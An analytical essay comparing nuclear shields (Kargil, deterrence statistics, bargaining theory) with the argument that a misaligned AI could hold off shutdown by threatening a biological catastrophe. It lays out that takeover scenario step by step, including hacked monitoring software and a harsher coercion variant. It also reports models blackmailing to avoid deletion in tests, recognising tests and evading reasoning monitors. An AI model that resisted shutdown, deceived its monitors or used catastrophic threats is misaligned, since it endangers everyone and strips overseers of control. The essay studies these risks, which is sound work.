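# Nuclear shields and AI threats of catastrophe: where the comparison breaks down

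## What a nuclear shield is and when it works

A nuclear shield is the protection a nuclear arsenal gives a state that commits limited aggression, because the victim fears that a full response would end in nuclear war. The idea comes from the study of deterrence, which developed during the Cold War. Since then, scholars have debated it mostly in relation to South Asia, where India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and were fighting each other a year later. Some writers now think that an AI system able to cause a catastrophe could protect its own gains in the same way. How well the comparison holds depends on what a shield requires of a state and on whether shields work for states at all, which is still debated.

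Deterrence means threatening harm to keep another party from acting. Compellence, a term from the economist Thomas Schelling, means threatening harm to make another party do something, such as give up what it holds. A fait accompli is a quick seizure that leaves the victim to either accept the loss or escalate to undo it. A secure second strike is the ability to retaliate with forces that survive an enemy's first strike, such as missiles on submarines at sea.

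A fait accompli lets a state deter instead of compel. A state that demands a province has to compel its target to hand it over, and the target can simply refuse. Once the state has seized the province, it only has to deter the victim from taking it back, and the victim has to make the next dangerous move. If the state also has a secure second strike, the victim cannot avoid the risk of nuclear retaliation by destroying the state's arsenal first.

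### The stability–instability paradox

The theory behind the nuclear shield is older than most nuclear arsenals. Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia* traces it to 1954, when the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart wrote that the hydrogen bomb made limited war more likely to the same extent that it made full-scale war less likely. The American deterrence theorists Glenn Snyder and Robert Jervis later gave the idea its standard form.

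When two rivals each have a secure second strike, neither can win a nuclear war, so neither will start one on purpose, and each knows this about the other. A threat to answer a border raid with nuclear weapons is then hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicide. A state that thinks it can win a conventional war can therefore start one and expect losses it can bear. The stability–instability paradox is that the safer both sides feel from nuclear war, the safer it is to start a small conventional war.

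American planners worried about this in the 1950s, as Kapur recounts in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005). They believed that the Soviet army could overrun Western Europe, and they doubted that Soviet leaders would expect the United States to sacrifice its own cities for France or Germany. So they deliberately made escalation more likely by stationing troops in Europe as a trip wire and putting tactical nuclear weapons where an invader would have to either attack them or face their use. Trager's *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024) reaches a matching result with a formal model, in which the chance of conventional war falls sharply when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons.

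Kapur argues that South Asia reverses the pattern of Cold War Europe, where the state that might want to move the borders also had the stronger army. Pakistan wants to move the border in Kashmir but has the weaker army. Kapur estimates that about six weeks into a crisis India could field roughly 28 divisions against Pakistan's 21, with twice the combat aircraft. If everyone were certain that a war would stay conventional, India could answer any Pakistani raid with an invasion and win. Pakistan can raid safely only because a big war might go nuclear.

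But if the conflict could go nuclear too easily, Pakistan would not dare to raid either. A weak aggressor needs the risk of nuclear escalation to be low after a raid but serious if the victim responds with full force. Scholars have used the name "stability–instability paradox" for both this mechanism and the Cold War one, and Kapur complains, fairly, that they often do not say which they mean. A nuclear shield in the sense used here works by Kapur's mechanism, because the victim holds back for fear that its own full response could lead to nuclear escalation.

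### Kargil, 1999

The case that everyone argues about is Kargil. India and Pakistan have disputed Kashmir since independence in 1947, and a military boundary, the Line of Control, separates the part that each holds. In the winter after the nuclear tests, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line in the mountains near the town of Kargil. Kapur (2008), in *Ten Years of Instability in a Nuclear South Asia*, describes them as army troops disguised as local militants. They belonged to the Northern Light Infantry, with some civilian insurgents in support, but Pakistan's government said that they were mujahideen, irregular fighters acting on their own. (Years later it admitted that its forces had gone in, though only, it said, after the fighting had begun.)

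The intruders took positions up to 12 kilometres inside Indian-held territory, along a front of about 150 kilometres. From those heights they could cut the road that supplied Indian troops further north, including those on the Siachen Glacier, which both countries claim. It was a textbook fait accompli. The planners expected India to find the peaks too hard to retake, and they meant to hold them and bargain.

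India was slow to see what had happened. On 5 May 1999 an army patrol disappeared. Ganguly, in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, reports that India first estimated about 100 intruders, then 800 by the middle of the month and far more by the end. The first assaults went straight uphill, and many soldiers died. On 26 May the air force joined in. The government ordered both services to stay on the Indian side of the Line, even though crossing it could have made the job easier.

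On 31 May Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmed, said that his country would "not hesitate to use any weapon in our arsenal" to defend its territory. Most observers took this as a veiled nuclear threat. But the Indian army kept retaking the mountains peak by peak, and by 20 June it had regained the whole Batalik sector, one of the main areas of the incursion. An American general, Anthony Zinni, told Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif to end the incursion. Sharif flew to Washington on 4 July hoping to save face, but President Clinton insisted on an unconditional withdrawal. On 12 July Sharif called for a withdrawal on television, still referring to the intruders only as mujahideen, and within days the first of them were leaving. Kapur puts the death toll at more than 1,000.

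Kapur argues that Pakistan's nuclear arsenal shielded it, and that its leaders would not have launched the Kargil operation without that shield. In 1971 India defeated Pakistan so badly that East Pakistan broke away as Bangladesh, and for years afterwards Pakistan stopped challenging India over Kashmir. It started again in the late 1980s, as it was acquiring a nuclear capability. Benazir Bhutto, twice prime minister, told Kapur that the army had brought her a plan much like Kargil in 1989 and again in 1996, and that nuclear capability gave the officers confidence that India could not respond with conventional war. Jalil Jilani, a former foreign ministry official, told him that the nuclear tests had made Pakistan's leaders more willing to challenge India. Jilani also thought the bomb was useful because a clash between nuclear powers would frighten the rest of the world into mediating.

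Ganguly, a political scientist at Indiana University, asks why the same war stayed so small when India had the forces to widen it, an angry public and an election coming. He does not believe that concern for world opinion could have held back a government with few qualms about using force, and he points out that the fighting continued well after the Americans stepped in. He concludes that Pakistan's nuclear arsenal was the main source of Indian restraint and so prevented a wider war.

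Ganguly and Kapur disagree less than they seem to. In a book with Devin Hagerty, which Kapur quotes, Ganguly accepts that Pakistan probably would not have tried Kargil without nuclear weapons. Kapur accepts that fear of nuclear war led India to rule out a full-scale attack. They disagree about whether the same fear kept India behind the Line of Control, and Kapur has the better evidence. V. P. Malik, India's army chief at the time, told Kapur that the concern was mainly international support, and that India would have crossed the line if the battle had gone badly. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, then prime minister, said that nothing had been ruled out: "We never thought atomic weapons would be used." Ganguly has no such statements and calls his own conclusion an inference.

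Retired leaders do not like to look frightened, but Kapur replies that these same men admit the bomb deterred them from all-out war, so they had little reason to hide a smaller fear. That seems mostly right, although a general may find it easier to admit to a respectable fear of all-out war than to a smaller, embarrassing one.

Then there are those who think the arsenal did almost nothing. Negeen Pegahi, in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*, argues that the four generals who planned Kargil barely thought about nuclear weapons, which Pakistan could not yet operate anyway. The timing has another explanation, in her view. Pervez Musharraf, who had pushed a plan of this kind for years, became army chief in October 1998 under a prime minister who paid little attention to such things. As for India's restraint, she compares 1999 with 1965, when India did cross the border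 in reply. In 1965 about 30,000 Pakistanis came over and threatened the whole Kashmir Valley. In 1999 about 1,500 threatened the route to a glacier. India wanted them out, and going up the mountain after them was the direct way to do it. (She puts the deaths at about 700, lower than Kapur does.)

Her point about India's aims is good and doesn't depend on nuclear weapons. The claim about the planners is harder to reconcile with what Bhutto remembered the army telling her, though Bhutto was describing plans she had rejected years earlier.

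Whichever account is right, Pakistan lost the heights. If the arsenal protected anything in 1999, it protected Pakistan from invasion, not the ground Pakistan had taken. India's planning in the next crisis fits this. After gunmen attacked its parliament in December 2001, India sent 500,000 troops to the border and the Line, and by May 2002 its generals were preparing to drive three corps into Pakistan. V. K. Sood, a former vice chief of the army, told Kapur that India had the strength to cut Pakistan in two, but that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons if it tried. So the plan was instead to draw Pakistani forces into battle and damage them. India did not attack, and Kapur thinks this was mainly because its leaders believed the pressure was already working.

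### What the statistics show

A single war can fit many theories, so political scientists have also used statistics. They usually compare pairs of states, year by year, to see whether pairs with nuclear weapons fight more or less than pairs without them.

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found a pattern that fits the paradox. The odds of war dropped steeply when both states in a pair had nuclear weapons, but they kept taking risks in smaller disputes. Disputes and wars were both more likely when only one state had them.

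This result did not hold up well. Bell and Miller (2013) report that they reproduced the published numbers from the author's own data and code, then found a computational error that had inflated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. The original study had found that two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller 2015), the full reanalysis, uses methods that they consider more suitable and finds that such pairs are not significantly less likely to fight wars, and not significantly more or less likely to fight at low levels. The history of each pair matters a lot. India and Pakistan were clashing long before they had the bomb, so the fact that they clashed afterwards is weak evidence that the bomb was the cause.

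Bell and Miller did find more low-level conflict where only one side had nuclear weapons. Nuclear states seemed to widen their interests and pick quarrels with countries they had not fought before. A shield should also let them go after stronger opponents who had previously deterred them, but they did not regularly do so. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, a later reanalysis, ties the increase in conflict to two choices of method, using every possible pair of states and pooling all the pairs in one regression, and finds that the emboldening effect is less robust under other methods.

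Some evidence points the other way. In *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states hold back from violence, although nuclear weapons have little effect on how often crises happen. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) argue that earlier studies got mixed results because they left out indirect conflict. When they include a measure of it, they find that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to fight each other indirectly. This is relevant to Kargil, where Pakistan disguised a direct attack as an indirect one.

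None of these numbers is strong evidence. Nine states have nuclear weapons, which makes at most 36 pairs, and most of those pairs have never had a serious reason to fight. With so few relevant cases, a study could find "no significant effect" even if there was a real effect in two or three of them.

Other researchers have studied whether nuclear weapons help a state get its way by threats. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann are the leading sceptics. In their chapter *Standoffs*, they use 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001, which are demands to change the status quo backed by a threat of force. They count a threat as a success only if the target gives in before the challenger has to fight. Perkovich (2017) reports the results in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of the book that contains the chapter. Nuclear states succeeded 20 percent of the time and other states 32 percent.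 Nuclear challengers facing non-nuclear targets succeeded 16 percent of the time, against 33 percent for challengers without nuclear weapons. In a second set of 348 territorial disputes, nuclear states won concessions 35 percent of the time and other states 36 percent.

Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons for the failures. Nuclear weapons are no use for seizing a city that a state wants to keep. Using them would bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies. And a state trying to gain something usually has less at stake than the state trying not to lose it, so nobody believes it would accept those consequences. Argentina had no nuclear weapons when it seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, but nuclear-armed Britain still could not get it to leave by threats and had to fight.

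Some of this may come from which threats are in the data. A target that fears the bomb may give way before anyone issues a formal threat, which leaves mostly stubborn targets in the recorded cases. Downes and Glaser raise this objection in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* and say that researchers have to separate crises a target could have avoided from threats that take it by surprise. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024), puts the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 percent, which is low but not hopeless. Sechser and Fuhrmann had claimed in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) that their result survives corrections for selection.

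Most of this dispute doesn't bear on shields, because a state attempts compellence before it holds the territory and a shield is supposed to help afterwards. But Sechser and Fuhrmann also tested the shield idea directly, asking whether states became more likely, once they had nuclear weapons, to challenge borders by force, to escalate, or to win territorial disputes by fighting. According to Perkovich, they found scant evidence for any of these effects and named Russia's behaviour in Ukraine as a possible exception.

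### Two later tests

Russia began its full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Vladimir Putin opened the war with a veiled nuclear warning to anyone who might interfere. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so if there was a shield, it worked mainly on Ukraine's backers. NATO governments did send arms and money while keeping their armies out. Park (2026), in *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling*, treats this as a clear case of a shield, arguing that Russia invaded confident that its arsenal would stop the West from intervening directly. That is plausible, although NATO had no treaty duty to defend Ukraine and had reason enough to avoid even a conventional war with Russia. Russia's arsenal probably helped keep the strongest armies out of the war, but it did not stop Ukraine from fighting for its land. In November 2022 Ukraine retook the city of Kherson, weeks after Moscow had declared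 the whole region part of Russia, and in August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into the Russian region of Kursk. Russia used no nuclear weapons either time.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is harder to interpret. After insurgent attacks that India blamed on Pakistan, India struck with drones and long-range precision weapons, and Pakistan hit back at military targets. The two sides stopped within days, with American mediation. Park sees this as nuclear opportunism by India, whose leaders could punish Pakistan because they trusted both arsenals to keep the fighting limited. It could equally be a sign that Pakistan's shield had weakened, since India hit targets in Pakistani Punjab, well beyond the Line of Control, which it had refused to cross in 1999. Park also attributes the quick acceptance of mediation to nuclear fear. He therefore counts both the outbreak and the end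 of the fighting as support for his theory, and it is hard to see what could have counted against it. Neither country tried to take and keep territory, so the episode shows that nuclear states will exchange limited strikes, but not whether either could have kept territory it seized.

### Bargaining and the tolerance rule

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, is the usual starting point for explaining why a victim would accept a loss it could reverse. In its model, war harms both sides, so there should nearly always be a deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states want the same land, worth 100. The stronger would win a war 60 percent of the time, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. Fighting is then worth 50 to the stronger state (60 minus 10) and 30 to the weaker (40 minus 10). Any split that gives the stronger state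 between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than war.

Fearon asked why states fight anyway. One reason is that they have private knowledge of their own strength and resolve, and an incentive to bluff about it. Another is the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides want fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

Nuclear danger widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. If the risk of escalation raises what each side expects to lose in a war from 10 to 25, the stronger state can take up to 85 before the weaker one would rather fight. In a fait accompli, a state takes something within that range without negotiating. It risks misjudging where the range ends, roughly as Pakistan's generals did at Kargil, where the force of the Indian counterattack surprised them.

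The defender's side of this can be put more simply. The rule that follows is this text's own illustration, and none of the authors above proposes it. A defender tolerates a gain when

L < p × D

where L is the defender's loss if the gain stands, p is the chance that resistance triggers the catastrophe, and D is the damage that the catastrophe would do. Let L be 10, D be 1,000 and p be 2 percent. Then p × D is 20. By resisting, the defender could save 10 at an expected cost of 20, so the gain stands. The defender would fight if p fell below 1 percent, or if the loss grew past 20.

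The chance p depends on the particular act of resistance, as Kargil shows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p was 0.2 percent for retaking the mountain posts and 2 percent for a full invasion of Pakistan. Then p × D is 2 for retaking the posts and 20 for the invasion. If India's loss from not resisting was 10, it would retake the posts but not invade Pakistan, which is what it did.

Even if using the weapons would be suicide, p can be above zero because, as Schelling argued, a threat can leave something to chance. A crisis can slide into nuclear war without anyone deciding on it. In Kapur's example, if India had crossed the Line and advanced quickly, Pakistan might have feared for its nuclear command system and mistaken a limited attack for a fatal one.

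The rule leaves out a good deal. Resistance can fail, and it kills people even when nothing escalates, so a defender may tolerate more than the rule allows. But giving in once may also invite the next demand, in which case the true L includes more than the land in question. Governments also don't actually multiply probabilities by damages. Still, the rule shows which quantities a would-be taker has to consider, and the five requirements for a shield follow from them.

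1. A known owner. The defender has to know whose catastrophe it is risking. Pakistan disguised its soldiers at Kargil, but it never disguised its bomb, which it had tested for the world to see.

2. Something to hold. The taker needs a possession, a ridge or a province, that it already sits on and that the defender would have to come and get. Otherwise it is back to making demands, and the record of nuclear demands is poor.

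3. A believed threat. What counts is the p in the defender's mind, for the response that the defender is actually considering. India's leaders believed in the danger when they thought about invading Pakistan. By their own account they did not believe in it when they thought about crossing the Line of Control.

4. Weapons that survive attack. If the defender can destroy the arsenal in one blow, there is no D left to fear. The defender then has a reason to strike early. Krepon warns that new nuclear states are slow to acquire a secure second strike, and counts this among the reasons why the first years of a nuclear rivalry are the most dangerous.

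5. Gains that stay limited. L has to remain below p × D, and the defender has to expect that it will. States get some help here, because conquered land usually pays its new owner slowly. If the defender thinks that a loss of 10 today will be a loss of 50 in a few years, then 50 is the number to set against 20, and it does better to fight now.

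## The argument that a dangerous AI could shield itself the same way

In 2023 Carl Shulman, who researches catastrophic risks from AI, argued that a misaligned AI could hold off governments much as a nuclear power does. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The argument takes up only a few minutes of *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about how AI systems could take power from humans, and Shulman left some of the steps implicit.

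### Shulman's argument, step by step

Shulman starts with a scenario in which many AI systems all want to take power and have hacked the servers they run on. The software that developers use to train, monitor and restrain the AIs runs on the same servers, so it no longer restrains them, though its reports may still look fine. But the AIs depend on a few giant server farms, which are easy to find and which people can still destroy.

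Shulman acknowledges that an AI in that position would usually do best to keep quiet. If nobody suspects it, people will go on building chips, factories and robots for it until the robots stop taking orders. Using threats as a shield is therefore a fallback for an AI that cannot wait. Its developers may be about to replace it, a rival AI may want to act first, or someone may be close to discovering the danger. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also think an AI facing replacement could have reason to act without being sure its plan would work.

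From there the argument runs as follows.

1. The AI can produce a weapon that would kill most people. Shulman picks biological weapons because they depend least on heavy equipment such as uranium mines and centrifuges. The Soviet Union put about 50,000 people into a biological weapons programme and did not get very far with the technology of the time. Shulman expects AI with far greater scientific ability to do much better.

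2. The AI demonstrates this ability to governments. In Shulman's view it is then "playing at the level of the superpowers", and dealing with it is more like diplomacy with a nuclear state than like policing a criminal.

3. Governments that had planned to destroy the server farms hesitate, because the AI might kill most of their citizens in return.

4. The AI tells them not to interfere and promises to treat people well if they comply. Students of deterrence call such a promise assurance. It may or may not be true, and governments have no good way to check.

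5. The AI uses the pause to build robots and factories that could keep it running without people.

Once it has those, destroying the server farms would no longer finish it off.

Here the AI demands only that people leave it alone, so its threat is a deterrent. Because the AI is already running, it has the same advantage that a state gets from a fait accompli.

Patel objected that a government might do better to let most of its population die than to lose all power to the AI, since the AI was obviously trying to take over. Shulman replied that officials would be choosing between certain death now and a future in which they might catch up or the AI might keep its promises.

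The tolerance rule, L < p × D, helps show where they disagree. L, the loss from holding back, is now the harm of an AI takeover multiplied by the chance that holding back leads to one. If a takeover would be exactly as bad as the mass death the AI threatens, a government should hold back only if it thinks a takeover is less likely than the weapon's release after a strike. Shulman's "certain death" puts the chance of release near 100 percent, so the government should hold back. But suppose, with invented numbers, that officials put that chance at 20 percent, because the strike might also destroy the AI's means of using the weapon, and put the chance of takeover at 50 percent. Then they should strike. Shulman's reply works only if governments are almost certain the threat would be carried out, or if they find a takeover unlikely or bearable.

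Shulman said of the threat, "On its own, this isn't enough to takeover everything", but he thought it would hold off a lot of countermeasures. He expected the AI to combine it with other tools, such as bargains with states that had fallen behind in AI. This modest claim fits what happened at Kargil.

### How stable would the standoff be?

Shulman uses the phrase "mutually assured destruction", which suggests a balance like the one between Washington and Moscow. Bengio and colleagues make the same comparison, but point out that such a peace stops being stable if one side finds a reliable way to destroy the other. They expect any deal between humans and a self-preserving AI to last only until the AI can take over. In Shulman's argument, the AI spends the pause working towards a takeover.

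Governments could anticipate that an AI would shield itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a security dilemma in which humans fear that the AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects humans to shut it down. Each side may then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. Nuclear rivals faced the same danger before they had secure second-strike forces, and some of them avoided war during that period, but they were not waiting for the other side to become unbeatable.

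The destruction also may not be "mutual" in the sense that matters for deterrence. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that a highly capable AI outside human control may not respond to threats of punishment at all, because it need not share the incentives that make such threats work on people. Shulman similarly worries that an AI may not mind losing individual copies of itself. If this is right, governments could still destroy the AI's servers, but threatening to do so might not deter it.

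He also described a harsher version of the threat. The AI first develops a countermeasure, then releases something that will kill people soon but not immediately. It uses the countermeasure to save only those who surrender, and people who are still deciding can see the others die.

The AI is now compelling people to surrender rather than shielding itself, and nuclear states have a poor record with compellence. But they have trouble making their threats believed, whereas this AI would already have carried out its threat. People would only need to judge whether it would hand over the countermeasure, and they could see how it had treated those who surrendered earlier. The threat would also divide its victims, because even a country that wanted everyone to resist together would have a strong reason to give in before its neighbours did.

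### What counts as catastrophic leverage

The power Shulman describes is catastrophic leverage, meaning an AI system's ability to cause mass death or the collapse of vital infrastructure, used as a threat to gain or keep something. The harm has to be enormous, and the AI has to make it depend on what people do. Catastrophic leverage is easy to confuse with blackmail of an individual, an attack without a demand, or the threats states make against each other's AI projects.

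AI models have already tried blackmail in tests. A commentary by LawAI, a research organisation, discusses experiments in which Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, put models in scenarios where they were about to be replaced. In one run GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, reasoned that it should use something sensitive about a man called Kyle Johnson to make him postpone or stop its deletion. An organisation can defeat that sort of threat by giving the decision to someone else. A government can't do this when an AI threatens the whole population, because everyone who could take over the decision is also a target. Shulman suggests that an AI might threaten to assassinate particular leaders. That threat is between the two but closer to blackmail, because a successor can replace a leader who is killed.

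If an AI makes no demand and will attack whatever people do, they have no reason to hold back, because resisting won't make things worse and might help. Many popular accounts of AI disaster involve such attacks. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, for example, describes a rogue AI that cripples infrastructure or develops weapons, but doesn't mention bargaining.

Under a 2025 proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, states would threaten to sabotage any rival's AI project that aimed at world domination. The expectation of sabotage is meant to keep every state from trying. In IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, states also fear a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans. If the United States built one and lost control of it, the AI could disempower both China and the United States, so China would have reason to stop the project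 even if it did not expect the United States to gain from it.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that the proposal's nuclear analogy holds, because cyberattacks or sabotage might not do enough damage to the project that worries a rival most. It also suggests that such a regime could make misaligned AI more likely, because states may come to train their leading systems for use against their adversaries. Catastrophic leverage could also undermine the whole scheme, since a state otherwise willing to destroy a rival's data centre might hold back if the AI inside could retaliate by releasing a plague.

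People can also use AI to make threats. In September 2026 CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) summarises James Fearon's view that advanced AI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear states but could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more actors. A state or terrorist group that got such a weapon with an AI's help would still have members, money and usually a location, so the ordinary theory of deterrence would apply to it fairly well, but the theory is harder to apply to an AI acting for itself.

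### What AI systems could do in late 2026

Shulman assumes a very capable AI. It has to be able to take over well-defended computers, design an extraordinary weapon, and get someone or something to make it, all without being stopped. Some of the evidence on how close AI systems are to this comes from system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has sections on dangerous capabilities, misaligned behaviour in realistic work settings, and how well people can monitor the model.

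OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities on a scale that includes High and, at the top, Critical. In November 2026 it released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, and rated both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating for self-improvement, the ability to help develop better AI.

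The latest models have improved less in biology than in hacking. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an independent assessment, found the model highly capable but found no distinct step change from earlier ones. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that either model deserves a Critical rating in biology, though without much confidence. OpenAI also gave a High rating to GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model released in October only to approved organisations. OpenAI cautions that its tests measure particular skills and do not fully examine the ability to cause biological harm, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026).

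Anthropic similarly decided that its strongest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the company's second biological and chemical threshold, which concerns novel weapons. In an exercise with expert teams using the model, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic never made clear what result would have crossed the threshold. The complaint is fair, because a threshold that nobody can state in advance provides little warning.

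All of this concerns knowledge, but a weapon also has to be built. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* describes a SecureBio and RAND analysis of a 2025 laboratory trial in which language models failed to help novices and frequently gave them wrong advice. Those models are now old, and an AI might find more skilled helpers. Still, an AI acting for itself would need robots or people to do the physical work, and the people would have to be willing, paid or deceived.

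The evidence on hacking, where Shulman's story begins, is more worrying. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got through in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

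AISI's results have important caveats. It tested versions of the models without the usual guardrails and gave them more access to the network's internal systems than it had intended, although no login details. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports AISI's warning that a real attacker would first have to get in, then avoid or outrun any security team watching the network. In tests by the firm Irregular, no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. However, AISI believes its results understate what the models can do.

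None of these tests shows that a model wants to take over anything. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats misalignment as a separate threat. It claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour without the company's knowledge is very unlikely. It also acknowledges, as a limit of its case, that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Good results count for less when a model recognises the test, and this problem matters more with each release. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning.

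According to Axios's summary, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of human control. The report came out before GPT-6.2, but nothing in the later biological ratings overturns that conclusion, and no developer claims to have a model that could do what Shulman describes. Some well-placed people think this could change quickly. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there is a roughly one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. These are guesses, though he knows the field about as well as anyone.

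### RAND's doubts about extinction

Researchers at RAND, an American institute that helped develop nuclear strategy during the Cold War, asked how an AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. His team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

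Vermeer's team looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change as ways an AI could cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, the team thought some people would probably survive and could rebuild. It judged engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but isolated communities would be very hard to reach, and a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. Ordinary global warming would not be enough, although huge quantities of far stronger greenhouse gases could be. Vermeer does not call the idea of extinction by AI absurd, but he concludes that it would be "immensely challenging" to bring about and that an AI would have to overcome major constraints.

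This work is useful, but it answers a different question from the one Shulman's argument raises. The team deliberately set aside anything short of extinction, and a threat can work with much less. Governments fear nuclear weapons even though the team found that using all of them would probably leave survivors.

RAND's list of what an AI would need to wipe out humanity is more relevant. The team thought the AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, control the physical systems that create the danger, persuade people to help, hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed. An AI that only wants leverage would not need the goal of extinction. It would not strictly need to outlast humanity to make a threat either, though governments might doubt a threat that would destroy the AI as well. But it would still need physical control of a weapon, and it would need human help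 and secrecy at least until the weapon was ready. These requirements are the weak points in Shulman's first step, and better scores on biology tests would not remove them.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI which had already taken control could spend as long as it liked killing everyone, and could make some people do the work. That may be true after a takeover, but an AI that needs a shield has not yet taken control, and it has to finish its preparations before someone switches it off.

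### Testing the argument against the five conditions

If an AI does one day have such a weapon, whether the weapon protects it will depend on the same five conditions that a state's nuclear shield has to meet. The table pairs each condition with the part of Shulman's argument that relies on it.

| Condition of a state's shield | What Shulman's argument needs | Where an AI might differ from a state |
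|---|---|---|
| A known owner | Governments know that an AI has the weapon, and which servers they would have to spare | An AI has good reasons to hide, and people could pose as one |
| Something to hold | The AI already has the servers, so that governments must act to take them back | People own the buildings and supply the electricity |
| A believed threat | Governments expect a strike on the servers to set off the weapon | The AI may still need people to keep it running |
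| Weapons that survive attack | The AI can still carry out its threat after people strike, shut down or retrain it | Its hardware is easy to find, but it can copy itself |
| Gains that stay limited | Governments think that they can live with the pause | The AI wants the pause in order to escape human control |

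## Attribution and deniability

During the Kargil conflict, Pakistan denied that its soldiers were involved, but it never denied having nuclear weapons. A state can deny a raid and still have a nuclear shield, because everyone knows who owns the arsenal. An AI that has escaped its developers' control has reason to hide its very existence, since people who learn of it can look for its servers and switch them off. But a government that doesn't know the AI exists has no reason to hold back for fear of it, so the AI can't use a threat to deter that government without revealing itself.

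Attribution means establishing who carried out an act, with enough confidence to respond, and deniability is an actor's ability to make its authorship doubtful. Doubt helps a thief or a spy. It weakens a threat, and the tolerance rule can show by how much. The rule L < p × D assumes the defender is sure that whoever makes the threat has the weapon. If the defender only believes this with probability q, it tolerates the gain when

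L < q × p × D

In the earlier example, a defender with no doubts held back because it would lose 10 by doing so and expected to lose 20 by resisting. If the defender instead thinks there is a 60 percent chance of a hoax, q is 0.4, its expected loss from resisting falls to 8, and it resists. With these numbers, the threat works only if the defender thinks it more likely than not that the sender has the weapon.

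Governments would have good reason to suspect a hoax, since anyone can write a threatening message and sign it as a rogue AI. In Shulman's argument, the AI answers such doubts with a demonstration. But a demonstration leaves evidence. If the AI sends a pathogen sample, investigators can start by looking for the people who made and delivered it.

The demand can expose the AI too. A state announces which territory it will defend, and its opponents can keep away. If an AI wants governments to spare a particular data centre, it has to tell them which one, and then they know where to attack. It could hide its location by forbidding them to touch any data centre, but then they would have to leave every one running and unsearched, which makes L much larger. They might also set off the threat by accident, because an AI could mistake ordinary maintenance shutdown of the data centre it was running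 in for an attack. A government that can't tell what would provoke the AI gains less by complying.

### Threats under a lasting name

Some criminals make threats while staying anonymous. Ransomware gangs break into an organisation's computers, encrypt or steal its data, and demand money. The victim rarely learns who the gang's members are. It knows only a brand name and, usually, a website where the gang lists its victims.

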